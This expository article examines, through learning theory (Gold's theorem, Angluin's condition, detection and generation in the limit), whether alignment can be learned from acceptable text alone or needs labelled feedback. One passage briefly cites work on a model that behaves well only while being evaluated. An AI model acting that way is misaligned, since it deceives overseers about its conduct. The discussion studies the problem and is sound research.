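# Can AI alignment be learned from human text alone, and is human feedback required?

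## The question and the model used to answer it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend and keeping them from acts that people would reject. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of this work starts after the model has learned to write. The model learns to write during pretraining, when it processes an enormous body of text, in the simplest case all written by humans, and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Later rounds of training then use judgements of the model's own outputs. The first question is whether those later rounds are necessary, since a sufficiently capable learner might work out from human text alone which outputs to avoid. The second is whether the judgements, if they are needed, have to come from people.

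Pretraining supplies a great deal of correction. At every position in a document, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token the author wrote. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) contrasts this with training on a pass-or-fail verdict for a finished program, a single bit that shows that the program failed but not where or why. By that measure, pretraining provides a much richer signal. But the signal only concerns what somebody wrote next in an existing document. Training lowers the probability of continuations the author did not choose, whether harmless or dangerous, and the model never composes a text of its own and learns that it was unacceptable. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats pretraining as learning from correct examples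 only, with no feedback on the learner's guesses.

Some people doubt that the missing verdicts matter much, because human text contains many explanations of what is wrong and why. *Large Language Models Can Provide Normative Assumptions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that nobody can deduce an agent's goals from its behaviour without assumptions about what the agent ought to want. It argues that language models have learned descriptions of those assumptions from human text, so users can elicit them. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, also on LessWrong, contains a similarly optimistic challenge: deep learning has hit very precise targets in text and images, so what theoretical barrier would stop it from learning good conduct from data too? Learning theory can answer that question, but only for a carefully simplified version of the problem.

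### What "aligned" means in the theorems

In the simplified version, a model is aligned if every output it can produce is in K, the set of acceptable outputs. The ground truth is whether an output is actually in K.

This is a thin notion of alignment because it leaves out a model's goals. Two models with the same outputs count as equally aligned, even if one behaves well only while doing so serves its goals. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a system adjusts its behaviour to cues that it is being evaluated, a finite record of good behaviour may fit several incompatible hypotheses about its alignment. The simplified version avoids this difficulty by assuming that the set of outputs a model can produce is fixed and does not change under evaluation. The notion also fits actions awkwardly. A sent email or an executed command can be called an "output",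 but whether it is acceptable depends on the state of the world at the time, and K has to account for that state.

### Three distinctions about evidence

People use the word "feedback" for several different things, and the results depend on which one a learner gets.

Examples may come with or without labels. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the traditional terms "text" for a presentation of only acceptable items and "informant" for one that includes both acceptable and unacceptable items, each labeled. A collection of sound medical advice is a text in this sense. Adding bad advice, clearly marked as bad, makes it more like an informant. Li and colleagues study an intermediate case, in which the learner sees pairs of items and knows that exactly one item in each pair is acceptable, but not which.

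It also matters whether the learner chooses which examples get labeled. A student who reads marked exam scripts sees labels only for answers other people gave, while a student who can ask "would this be right?" can get a label for any answer they want to check. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (Bai et al., 2025) formalizes the second situation by letting the algorithm name a string at each step and telling it, Yes or No, whether that string belongs to K. Showing that a learner needs labels does not show that it needs to choose which examples are labeled.

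The verdicts in the theorems come from the ground truth and are never wrong, but in practice they are somebody's estimates. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) distinguishes what people truly want from the feedback they give, which is shaped by their limited understanding of the task. The learner observes only the feedback. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known way of supplying verdicts, also relies on estimates. People rank a model's responses, and, as *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) describes, developers then fit a reward model to those rankings and use it to score new responses. Karbasi and colleagues take their theorems as support for RLHF, which is reasonable only to the extent that such estimates can substitute for the truth.

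### The formal model

The model goes back to E. Mark Gold, who in 1967 asked when a learner can infer a language from examples and proved that acceptable examples alone are often not enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, adapted it to machines that produce text, and Karbasi and colleagues adapted it to the detection of hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. In these papers, K is a set of grammatical strings or true statements rather than acceptable outputs. The proofs use only the fact that some outputs are in K and others are not, so they still hold if K is the set of outputs a model is allowed to produce.

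Let X be the set of all possible outputs. X is countable, meaning that one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with all finite texts over a fixed alphabet. The learner starts with a countable list of subsets of X, L₁, L₂, L₃, …, called the candidate collection. Each Lᵢ is one hypothesis about which outputs are acceptable. The acceptable set K is one of these subsets, but the learner does not know which.

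An adversary picks K from the list and then decides the order in which examples arrive. Nobody supposes that the internet is out to trick language models. The adversary is a device for stating a guarantee: a learner that succeeds against every adversary succeeds for every candidate and every order of presentation. The evidence can take three forms:

- A positive-only text is an infinite sequence w₁, w₂, w₃, … in which every item belongs to K and every member of K turns up sooner or later.
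- A labelled stream is an infinite sequence of pairs (w₁, y₁), (w₂, y₂), … in which every member of X turns up sooner or later, with y = 1 if the item belongs to K and y = 0 if it does not.
- A ground-truth query is a question of the form "is x in K?", where the learner chooses x and receives the correct answer.

The learner gives an answer after each new piece of evidence. It succeeds in the limit if all its answers are right from some finite step t* onward. The step t* may depend on K and on the order of the examples.

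A small example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan shows how weak this promise is. Suppose the candidates are the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. A learner can guess "even length" and switch to "all strings" if an odd-length string appears. This rule succeeds in the limit in both cases. But no fixed number of examples is enough to be sure, because an adversary can show as many even-length strings as it likes before the first odd-length one. If K is the set of even-length strings, the learner is right from the first step but can never be sure of it.

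Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026), in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, point out that this is far from practice, where engineers use validation metrics to decide when a model is ready. They define certifiable generation, a stricter standard than most of the theory uses. Under this standard, the learner must at some point declare success, and may do so only if its outputs would be acceptable under every candidate that still fits the evidence.

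Three tasks matter for alignment. The first two ask for knowledge of some kind and the last only for good behaviour.

Identification means naming the acceptable set: from some step on, the learner must output an index i for which Lᵢ = K.

In detection, the learner judges a particular model, whose possible outputs form a set G. The learner may test whether any given x is in G, and from some step on it must answer correctly whether G lies entirely inside K. Karbasi and colleagues give an example in which K is the even numbers. A model that produces multiples of 4 stays inside K, but a model that produces multiples of 3 does not, because 3 and 9 are odd.

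Generation requires that, from some step on, everything the learner outputs belongs to K and has not already appeared among the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan require every candidate to be infinite here, since otherwise the learner would eventually run out of new outputs. The learner does not have to cover all of K or determine exactly what belongs to it.

The learner can check whether any output x belongs to any candidate Lᵢ, but it cannot check whether x belongs to K unless the setting explicitly grants ground-truth queries. K is one of the candidates, but the learner is still trying to find out which one, so it does not know which candidate to check. It is like a traveller who carries the legal code of every country but does not know which country she is in. She can look up whether an act is legal in France or Peru, but not whether it is legal where she is.

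### One forbidden output

One example shows most of what follows from these definitions. Suppose the outputs are numbered 1, 2, 3, …, and either all of them are acceptable or exactly one is forbidden. The candidates for the set of acceptable outputs are then L₀, which contains every number, and, for each n, Lₙ, which contains every number except n. For instance, a model might be able to write any text, where at most one text would do harm and nobody has told the model whether there is one or which one it is.

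Suppose a learner receives a positive-only text that begins 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, with 7 missing. The number 7 may be forbidden (L₇), everything may be acceptable (L₀), or the forbidden number may be 5,000 (L₅₀₀₀). In the last two cases, 7 will appear later. The learner can determine that 7 belongs to L₀ and L₅₀₀₀ but not to L₇ before it sees any examples, so this doesn't help it tell which of the three is correct.

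For identification, the learner must eventually settle on the right n, or on L₀ if nothing is forbidden. For detection with a model G that can produce every number, the learner must eventually say whether G is aligned, and G is aligned only if K = L₀. For generation, the learner must, from some point on, keep producing new numbers without ever producing the forbidden one.

Li and colleagues study almost the same collection, which they call the co-singleton class. The only difference is that theirs lacks L₀, so exactly one number is always forbidden. In the even-length case, the rule was to guess the smaller set until an example contradicted it. That rule does not carry over directly, because there are now infinitely many smaller sets, and each omits a different number. Is there another rule, fixed in advance, that ends up on the right candidate whichever one is K and however the numbers arrive?

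### What the model leaves out

Real systems differ from this formal model in many ways. Users send prompts, and a reply that suits a nurse may not suit a child. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their generation result to a version with prompts, while Karbasi and colleagues work without them. The learner in the formal model has unlimited time and memory, and its examples contain no mistakes, though human text includes much that an AI should not repeat. Every output is either in K or outside it, so a rude remark and a recipe for a nerve agent count as equal errors. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) offers a graded alternative with many partial measures of good behaviour, each with its own threshold for acceptable loss. The learner sees only some of these measures and must do well on the rest. The formal model also assumes a single K, although people disagree about what an AI may say.

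Karbasi and colleagues argue that such simplifications strengthen an impossibility result, and they are mostly right. If a learner with unlimited computing power, error-free data and undisputed verdicts still cannot find the boundary of K, we should not expect a guarantee that a real learner, which has none of these advantages, will find it.

Some simplifications, though, make the learner's task harder than it might be in practice. One is the adversarial order of examples, but Karbasi and colleagues reply that their results also hold for examples drawn at random. The demand for perfection is harder to set aside, because a single unacceptable output counts as failure, while a developer might accept one in a billion. An impossibility theorem of this kind rules out a guarantee of getting everything right, but not a very good record.

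It also matters that the list of candidates is infinite. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) notes that a learner can identify any finite collection in the limit. Real outputs have a maximum length, so the number of possible acceptable sets is finite, but this does not help much. The learner could always guess that exactly the outputs it has seen are acceptable, but this guess would become correct only once the text had included every acceptable output, which no corpus will ever do for texts of even a few hundred words.

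A possibility result, by contrast, is only weak evidence about any system that somebody might build, because it proves that some learner succeeds in the limit, given clean examples and unlimited computation. Arenas and colleagues (2026), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*, found that generation requires an infeasible number of examples even for regular languages, which are among the simplest that computer scientists study. According to Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, the number of examples needed can exceed any bound that a computer could calculate in advance.

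## Why examples of acceptable text do not show what is unacceptable

Every rule the learner could follow fails on some order of examples. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) give the proof for the integers in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, where the candidates are the set of all integers and every set that lacks exactly one integer. The proof carries over directly to numbered outputs.

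### The withholding argument

The adversary first withholds output 1 and shows 2, 3, 4 and so on, which is what the learner would see if 1 were forbidden. If the learner never declares 1 forbidden, the adversary continues forever. The learner then sees every number except 1, so K is L₁, and the learner has missed a real prohibition. A successful learner must therefore declare 1 forbidden at some point, say after seeing 2, 3, 4 and 5. As soon as it does, the adversary shows 1.

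The learner now knows it was wrong. But it has seen only finitely many numbers, so the adversary can instead hold back the smallest number it has not yet shown, which is 6. Everything shown so far fits L₆, so the learner must eventually declare 6 forbidden or fail on L₆. When it declares 6 forbidden, the adversary shows 6 and holds back the next unseen number.

If at some stage the learner never makes the declaration, the adversary stays at that stage and the learner has missed a real prohibition. Otherwise the stages go on forever. Every number then appears eventually, because the adversary always releases the smallest number it was holding back. So K is L₀ and nothing was ever forbidden, yet the learner has declared a prohibition infinitely many times. Success in the limit allows only finitely many mistakes, so the learner fails on L₀.

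The proof describes the adversary as waiting to see what the learner does, although in the formal model it chooses K and the order of examples first. This is legitimate because the learner follows a fixed rule, so the adversary can work out in advance how the learner would respond to any sequence. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, makes this point about a closely related proof. The proof here only has to show that a bad sequence exists for each learner, and watching the learner is a convenient way to describe that sequence.

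Waiting longer before declaring a number forbidden does not help. If the learner waits until a number has been missing for a million examples, the adversary can hold the number back for that long and release it after the declaration. A learner that always treats every number as allowed would never raise a false alarm, but it would miss every real prohibition.

The same adversary defeats detection. A model that can produce every number is aligned only if no number is forbidden. The adversary leaves 1 out of the examples of acceptable output until the detector flags the model as misaligned, then shows 1, leaves out the next unseen number, and so on. If the detector eventually stops flagging the model, the number being left out is never shown and is forbidden, so the detector has missed a misaligned model. Otherwise, every number is eventually shown to be acceptable, and the detector has raised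 infinitely many false alarms about an aligned model.

The argument depends on L₀ being one of the candidates. Without L₀, the candidates form the co-singleton class of Li and colleagues, in which exactly one number is forbidden. The learner can then always guess that the smallest number it has not yet seen is the forbidden one. If 7 is forbidden, the numbers 1 to 6 all appear eventually and 7 never does, so the guess settles on 7. Acceptable examples alone are therefore enough to identify the forbidden number if the learner already knows that there is one, but they cannot show whether there is one.

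The argument still applies when some outputs are known to be unacceptable, because L₀ does not have to contain every possible output. Suppose the learner already knows of a thousand forbidden outputs and wonders whether there is one more. If we set those thousand aside and renumber the rest, the problem is the same as before. The learner has this problem whenever its list of prohibitions might be complete but might also lack one entry, which could be any of infinitely many outputs.

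### Gold's theorem

Gold's original 1967 proof used the same method on a different collection. In Johnson's version, the candidates form a growing chain L₁, L₂, L₃, …, each containing the one before it and more. One further candidate, L∞, contains everything in the chain. For instance, Lₙ could allow only outputs 1 to n, and L∞ could allow every numbered output. The adversary shows members of L₁ until the learner names L₁, then does the same with L₂, and so on up the chain. If the learner never names the current set, the adversary keeps showing members of that set, and the learner fails on it. If the learner names every set in turn, the examples eventually cover L∞, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

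*Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007), a survey of the field, explains that a learner can identify the collection of all finite sets by always guessing exactly the examples it has seen. Gold showed that no learner can identify the collection once a single infinite set is added. It follows that no learner can identify the regular languages, which are the sets that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, from acceptable examples alone. From labelled examples, however, a learner can identify even the context-sensitive languages, a far larger class, according to the abstract of Gold's paper reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography.

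Gold's theorem became famous in cognitive science through the argument that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, because adults rarely tell them which sentences are wrong. Johnson shows that supporters and critics of this argument often misunderstood the theorem, and some of their mistakes would be easy to repeat when discussing AI.

The theorem is about collections of candidate sets, not the complexity of any single set. If there were only one candidate, a learner could name it without seeing any examples, however complicated the set was. An infinite collection in which no two sets share a member is also easy to learn, because one example settles which set is K. The difficulty comes from how candidates contain one another. So the theorem does not support the worry that human values are too complex to learn from text. "Never produce output 7" is a very simple rule, but a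 learner cannot succeed if it has to consider all rules of that kind along with the possibility that there is no rule.

The theorem covers every function from examples to guesses, not just a naive learner. Johnson replies to critics who thought a learner could escape the theorem if it had the right biases or paid attention to what it fails to hear. Such learners are still functions from examples to guesses. The theorem also applies to a larger neural network or a better training method, as long as the learner gets only acceptable examples and the candidates stay the same.

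Johnson also points out that an example can include any amount of information, such as who was speaking and in what circumstances. This is relevant to the hope that human text will contain explanations of what is wrong as well as examples of what is right. Suppose that for every number n there is an additional output, the sentence "n is forbidden", which is acceptable exactly when it is true. If 7 is forbidden, K now contains every number except 7, plus the sentence "7 is forbidden". If nothing is forbidden, K contains all the numbers and none of these sentences. A learner can then assume that nothing is forbidden until one of the sentences appears, and believe the sentence when it does. This works because the text eventually includes every acceptable output, including the sentence about 7 if 7 is forbidden.

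So acceptable text can reveal a prohibition in some collections. But the learner in this example relies on two strong assumptions about the candidates, namely that the text states every prohibition and never states a false one. Human writing contains many prohibitions that nobody should follow, and it cannot mention every harmful output.

### Angluin's condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which collections a learner can identify. Each candidate Lᵢ must have a tell-tale set, which is a finite set Tᵢ ⊆ Lᵢ such that no candidate containing all of Tᵢ is a proper subset of Lᵢ (a subset missing at least one member of Lᵢ). Once the learner has seen all of Tᵢ, it can safely guess Lᵢ, because K cannot be a smaller candidate inside Lᵢ.

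A collection is unidentifiable if even one candidate has no tell-tale set, and L₀, the candidate "everything is acceptable", has none. Any finite set T of numbers leaves out some number n. Lₙ then contains all of T and is a proper subset of L₀, so T is not a tell-tale set for L₀. Therefore no finite amount of acceptable text can justify the conclusion that nothing is forbidden. For every other candidate Lₙ, even the empty set is a tell-tale set, because no other candidate is a subset of Lₙ.

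The withholding argument again proves this in general. If a candidate L has no tell-tale set, then some smaller candidate inside L always contains everything the adversary has shown so far. The adversary shows members of that smaller candidate until the learner names it, then shows the next unseen member of L and finds another smaller candidate that contains everything shown. The learner either fails to learn one of the smaller candidates or is wrong about L infinitely often.

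When every candidate has a tell-tale set, the following rule succeeds. After t examples, the learner looks at the first t candidates and guesses the earliest one that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale set has appeared in full. Suppose the examples come from K. After finitely many examples, K is among the candidates considered and its tell-tale set has appeared, so K qualifies from then on. No candidate listed before K can qualify forever. If an earlier candidate lacks some member of K, that member eventually appears and eliminates it. If an earlier candidate contains all of K and more, its tell-tale set can never appear in full, because K would then be a smaller candidate containing that set, which the definition rules out.

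Angluin's theorem requires that the tell-tale sets exist and that the rule have a procedure for listing the tell-tale set of any given candidate, as *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) points out. The second requirement matters mostly when the learner has to be a computer program, but the withholding argument applies to any learner, computable or not.

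The candidates must also be countable, meaning that they can be arranged in a list. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) restates Angluin's condition in topological terms and shows that no learner can identify an uncountable collection. There are only countably many finite sequences of examples, so a learner can name only countably many sets across all possible inputs. This rules out a learner that treats every set of outputs as a possible K, because there are uncountably many such sets.

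Some collections do satisfy the condition. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes Angluin's method for finite collections. The learner sorts the candidates so that each set comes before any larger set that contains it, and always guesses the first one that contains all the examples. This extends the rule from the even-length example to more than two sets. It fails for the one-forbidden-output collection because L₀ would have to come after infinitely many other candidates, so the learner would never reach it. Even for finite collections, the method can need a lot of memory. The paper proves that, for the languages that machines with at most s states can recognise, exact identification takes memory that grows exponentially with s.

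Infinite collections can satisfy the condition too. Suppose the i-th candidate is the set of all multiples of i. The number i alone is a tell-tale set for it, because any candidate that contains i also contains every multiple of i and so cannot be smaller. The learner can always guess the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. In the June 2025 version of their paper, Karbasi and colleagues use this collection as an illustration and mistakenly state that no detector exists for it, but their theorems do not depend on that claim.

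The multiples are an instance of a general result by Angluin, which Lange and colleagues describe. A learner can identify a collection of candidates if each output belongs to only finitely many of them. A number has finitely many divisors, so it belongs to finitely many sets of multiples, and a single example rules out all the others. Small changes to the candidates can add or remove this property. For example, Angluin studied patterns in which parts of a string may repeat. If every repeatable part must occur at least once, each string fits only finitely many patterns and a learner can identify the collection, but if strings may omit those parts, no learner can unless the alphabet has only one symbol.

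Unlike the multiples, a typical piece of acceptable text eliminates almost no candidate rules. For example, "Thank you for your letter" is acceptable under almost any rule that anyone would propose for an AI system. The one-forbidden-output collection is an extreme version of this, since every number belongs to all the candidates but one.

### Detecting whether a model is aligned

Developers usually ask only whether one particular model is aligned. Karbasi and colleagues prove that guaranteeing a correct answer is no easier than identifying the acceptable set exactly. For any countable collection of candidate sets, a detector that works from text containing only acceptable examples exists if and only if a learner can identify the acceptable set from such text. Their proof shows how to build either one from the other.

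A detector built from an identifier passes each new example to the identifier and takes the identifier's current guess. At step t, it checks whether any of the first t members of X, the set of all possible outputs, is an output of the model but lies outside the guessed set. If so, it declares the model misaligned, and otherwise aligned. Once the identifier has settled on K, an aligned model will pass every check. A misaligned model has some output outside K, at some position p in the numbering of X. The detector will catch it once the identifier has settled and t has reached p, both of which happen after finitely many steps.

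Building an identifier from a detector is harder. A natural way to identify K is to cross out every candidate that lacks one of the examples seen so far. This eventually removes each candidate that is missing a member of K, because every member of K eventually appears in the text. The only wrong candidates it never removes are those that are too permissive, meaning they contain all of K and something else. Every example belongs to K and therefore to these larger candidates too, so no amount of acceptable text can contradict them.

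A detector can rule out candidates larger than K. The learner treats each candidate as a model whose possible outputs are that candidate's members, and uses the detector to check whether every output is in K. The correct answer is yes for K itself and no for any larger candidate, which the detector eventually rejects.

The multiples show how the two tests complement each other. Let K be the even numbers. Once the learner sees 2, it can rule out the multiples of 3 and of every larger number. No example can rule out the multiples of 1, because they are all the numbers and so include every even number. But a model that produced every number would produce 1, which is odd, and the detector must eventually flag it, leaving only the multiples of 2.

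In the full procedure, the learner at step t considers only the first t candidates, so it has finitely many checks to make. It guesses the earliest candidate that contains all the examples and that the detector currently passes. If K first occurs at position z, each of the finitely many candidates before it eventually fails one of these tests for good, while K eventually passes both for good. Candidates after z may keep passing by accident, because infinitely many runs of the detector have yet to settle, but the learner never chooses them once K passes.

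This equivalence holds because the detector has to work for every model, including a model whose outputs make up exactly one of the candidates. If a model has only three possible outputs and the detector knows what they are, the detector can answer "misaligned" until all three have appeared in the text and "aligned" from then on. Acceptable text can confirm that an output is acceptable, so the detector will eventually confirm all three if the model is aligned. If the model has infinitely many possible outputs, the detector can never finish confirming them, so at some point it has to judge outputs it has not seen, and the adversary exploits that.

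### What labels change

Karbasi and colleagues' other main theorem is that detection is possible for every countable collection when the stream is labelled, meaning that it includes the unacceptable outputs and marks them as such.

The detector checks whether the model can produce each output marked unacceptable. It classifies the model as aligned until it finds one the model can produce, and as misaligned from then on. An aligned model can produce nothing outside K, so the detector never flags it. A misaligned model can produce some output outside K, and that output appears in the stream, marked unacceptable, at some finite step. The detector flags the model by that step.

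In the one-forbidden-output example, until the stream shows a number marked as forbidden, the detector outputs "aligned" for a model that can produce every number. The learner no longer has to interpret the absence of 7, because 7 will eventually appear, marked as either forbidden or acceptable.

This proof does not use the candidate collection or the outputs marked acceptable. Detection would work just as well with a stream that showed only the unacceptable outputs, as long as it included all of them and labeled them unacceptable. The detector also does not need to choose which outputs to test, because it takes the labels in whatever order the adversary presents them, though choosing can help in other ways.

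Identifying K from a labelled stream is nearly as simple. The learner guesses the first candidate that matches every label so far. Any wrong candidate, whether too permissive or too strict, differs from K on at least one output, and the learner rules it out once that output appears with its label.

The theorem requires the labels to be correct and to eventually cover every output that a misaligned model could produce, of which there may be infinitely many. A dangerous output may come a trillion places into the stream, and until then the detector will wrongly classify the model as aligned. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples reliable detection would need and whether it would still work if some of those examples were mislabeled.

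### How far this supports human feedback

Karbasi and colleagues present their results as support for RLHF, and their theorems do support the idea behind it. Information about unacceptable outputs can settle questions that no number of acceptable examples can, for alignment as well as hallucination. But the theorems do not prove the paper's stronger claim that expert feedback, particularly negative examples, is "fundamentally necessary" for automated detection.

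Karbasi and colleagues prove that correct labels are sufficient for every countable collection, and that acceptable text is insufficient for every collection that violates Angluin's condition. These results do not show that labels are necessary in general, which would require that no collection could be learned without them and that nothing else could replace them. The collection of multiples can be learned without labels, and other kinds of information can also help. Li and colleagues mention work by Peng and colleagues (2026), who added to Gold's model by giving the learner a record of the computation by which a machine accepts the examples. Learners could then identify languages across the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of language classes that starts with the regular languages. Elsewhere in their paper, Karbasi and colleagues make the more careful and accurate claim that the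 task is typically impossible "without additional assumptions or signals".

The theorems also don't specify who or what provides the labels. The word "expert" is part of the interpretation, while in the proof a label is just the correct answer to whether an output is in K. A machine that always answered correctly would therefore work as well as a person.

Karbasi and colleagues also cite experiments that fit the theory. Kamoi and colleagues found that language models are poor at spotting errors in other models' responses, and Tyen and colleagues found that a little human feedback greatly improves them. Karbasi and colleagues also discuss SelfCheckGPT, a method by Manakul and colleagues that uses no labels. It samples several answers from a model and treats disagreement among them as a sign of hallucination. The partial success of such methods also fits the theory, because a method can be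 useful without working for every K and every text.

Johnson thinks Gold's theorem has little practical significance for children learning to talk. He compares it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic. This causes no trouble for real calculators, because the truths they miss never come up in normal use. Similarly, children never encounter the bizarre sequences of sentences that Gold's proof requires, and they only have to learn something close to the language around them.

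Part of this applies to AI, since real training text does not come from an adversary either. But getting close to the right answer is less reassuring for an AI system than for a child. A child who misjudges a rare construction says something slightly odd, while a model that has missed one prohibition may produce the very output people most wanted to prevent, and some users will be looking for that output.

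### Allowing several guesses

Charikar and colleagues ask whether the learner would do better if it could make several guesses at once. At each step, their learner gives a list of k guesses, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every list contains K.

For the collection in which at most one output is forbidden, two guesses at a time are enough. The learner always guesses L₀, and its second guess is Lₙ, where n is the smallest number that has not yet appeared. If nothing is forbidden, L₀ is correct from the start. If 7 is forbidden, the second guess settles on L₇ once the numbers 1 to 6 have appeared.

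In ordinary machine learning, a list like this would help little extra, because a learner with labelled data that has narrowed the possibilities to k hypotheses can test them all on fresh examples and keep the one with the fewest errors. This test does not work when the learner sees only acceptable examples. If 7 is forbidden, every further example belongs to both L₀ and L₇, so the permissive guess, L₀, never makes a visible error.

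Charikar and colleagues prove that a learner can succeed with k guesses exactly when the collection splits into k smaller collections, for each of which the learner needs only one guess. If up to two outputs may be forbidden, three guesses are enough, because the sets missing zero, one and two outputs form three such collections.

Two guesses are not enough. If they were, the collection would split into two identifiable parts, A and B. Suppose L₀ is in A, where it has a tell-tale set T. Pick a number n outside T. The set that lacks only n contains T and is a proper subset of L₀, so it cannot be in A. It must be in B, where it has a tell-tale set T′. Now pick another number m outside both T and T′. The set that lacks only n and m contains both tell-tale sets and is a proper subset of both earlier sets, so it cannot be in A or B. This is a contradiction, because that set is one of the candidates.

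By the same reasoning, the learner needs m + 1 guesses when there are up to m forbidden outputs. If the number of forbidden outputs is finite but could be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of guesses is enough.

A list of guesses does not solve the detection problem either. When 7 has not appeared, the learner's two guesses are that nothing is forbidden and that 7 is forbidden. A model that can produce 7 is aligned under the first guess but not under the second. The list is more useful to a learner that has to produce its own outputs, because that learner can avoid everything that any of its guesses forbids. In this case, it can avoid 7 and still choose any other number.

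## Producing acceptable text without knowing the boundary

A learner that only has to produce acceptable outputs can succeed without ever finding out which outputs are forbidden, if any. Identification and detection fail because they depend on knowing this. In the example with at most one forbidden number, the learner can always output a number larger than any it has seen or produced so far. Suppose 7 is forbidden. Once a number above 7 has appeared in the text, everything the learner outputs is above 7 and therefore acceptable. If nothing is forbidden, all its outputs are acceptable.

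In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that something similar is possible for every countable collection of infinite candidate sets, including the many collections that no learner can identify. A single algorithm, given only acceptable examples, generates in the limit for all of them. This is the best theoretical reason to hope that human text might be enough. A model could learn to stay within K from acceptable examples alone, even though neither people nor the model could determine where K ends.

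### How the algorithm works

Sometimes a learner can find outputs that belong to every remaining candidate. In an example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, each candidate is a sequence of evenly spaced whole numbers that continues forever, either upwards from a starting point or in both directions. No learner can always identify the correct sequence. But after seeing 3 and 7, a learner can safely output 11, 15, 19 and so on, because every candidate that contains 3 and 7 also contains those numbers.

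The one-forbidden-output example has no such safe outputs, because for any unseen number n the learner picks, Lₙ fits the examples and forbids n. The learner therefore has to risk mistakes, and the algorithm must ensure that the mistakes eventually stop. Trusting the first candidate that fits the examples would not ensure this, because that candidate may allow all acceptable text and some unacceptable text too, in which case no acceptable example would ever rule it out.

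The algorithm handles this by preferring smaller sets. At step t it does the following:

1. It takes the first t candidates on the list and discards any that lack one of the examples seen so far.
2. It goes through the remaining candidates in order and marks one as "critical" if it is a subset of every remaining candidate before it. The first remaining candidate is always critical.
3. It outputs an unseen member of the last critical candidate.

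The critical candidates form a chain in which each set is a subset of the one before it. K eventually joins this chain permanently, because only finitely many candidates come before it on the list, and any of them that lacks a member of K drops out when that member appears in the text. The earlier candidates that never drop out contain all of K, which makes K critical. Every critical candidate after K is then a subset of K, so anything in the last set of the chain is acceptable, even though the learner can't tell which set is K.

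In the running example, suppose the list is L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on, and the text so far is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10. The learner considers L₀ to L₈. Only L₀ and L₇ contain all the examples, and both are critical. The learner therefore outputs the smallest unseen member of L₇, which is 11. It avoids 7 as a precaution, without concluding that 7 is forbidden. If 7 appears later, the learner avoids the next missing number instead.

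No finite number of checks can establish that one infinite set is a subset of another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this problem by comparing only the first m possible outputs in each set and increasing m as the learner searches for an output. If a candidate that looked like a subset turns out not to be one, the learner goes back to an earlier candidate. The learner can do this at most t − 1 times in step t, so the search always ends.

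### How much of the acceptable set the learner covers

The learner becomes safe by generating from narrower sets. Early on, it may use a candidate that is too permissive and produce unacceptable outputs. Later it moves to sets that may be much smaller than K, and it must keep narrowing them because it can never determine when it has gone far enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether every successful learner must give up breadth, meaning coverage of K, in this way.

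To answer that question, researchers have the learner choose a set of outputs at each step. This set, called its range, is everything it could produce if training stopped there. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) analyses two main standards for the range. Exact breadth requires that, from some step on, the range contains every unseen member of K and nothing else. Approximate breadth requires the range to stay inside K but allows it to miss finitely many members.

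Exact breadth is possible if and only if the collection satisfies Angluin's condition, so it is as hard as identification. If a generator's range is exactly the unseen part of K, no other candidate that matches the examples fits that range, so the range effectively identifies K.

Approximate breadth needs only a weaker version of the condition. Each candidate must still have a finite tell-tale set, but a smaller candidate may contain that set too if it lacks only finitely many of the larger one's members.

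Kalavasis and colleagues use the running example to show how the two standards differ. The example violates Angluin's condition, so exact breadth is impossible, but approximate breadth is possible because each Lₙ lacks only one member of L₀. The learner can allow every unseen number except the smallest. If 7 is forbidden, the learner's range is exactly right once 1 to 6 have appeared. If nothing is forbidden, the learner always leaves out one harmless number, though that number keeps changing.

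Giving up one harmless output loses very little, but only because the possible prohibition covers a single output. Suppose instead that either everything is acceptable or all odd numbers beyond some unknown point are forbidden. A learner can stay safe by producing only even numbers, but if everything is acceptable, it has given up half of the acceptable outputs. It isn't guaranteed to do much better with another strategy, because the adversary can stop showing odd numbers until the learner gives up all but finitely many of them, then show some more and stop again further along. Each time, the learner's range misses infinitely many acceptable outputs, so it fails even approximate breadth.

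Most prohibitions that matter for AI are more like the second example. A rule against helping people build weapons excludes an unlimited number of texts. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, even the regular languages fail the weaker condition.

They also consider stable learners, whose range eventually stops changing. Developers would want this if training is to converge on a final model. For stable learners, approximate breadth is as hard to achieve as exact breadth. This follows from the withholding argument. In the running example, the adversary can force the learner to remove one number after another from its range, so the range never settles.

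Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, use a different standard called exhaustive generation. At some point the examples stop and the learner continues on its own forever. Its outputs, together with the examples, must cover all of K, and only finitely many of its outputs after that point may be unacceptable. They prove that even this is impossible for some collections, and that the weaker form of Angluin's condition again determines which collections allow it.

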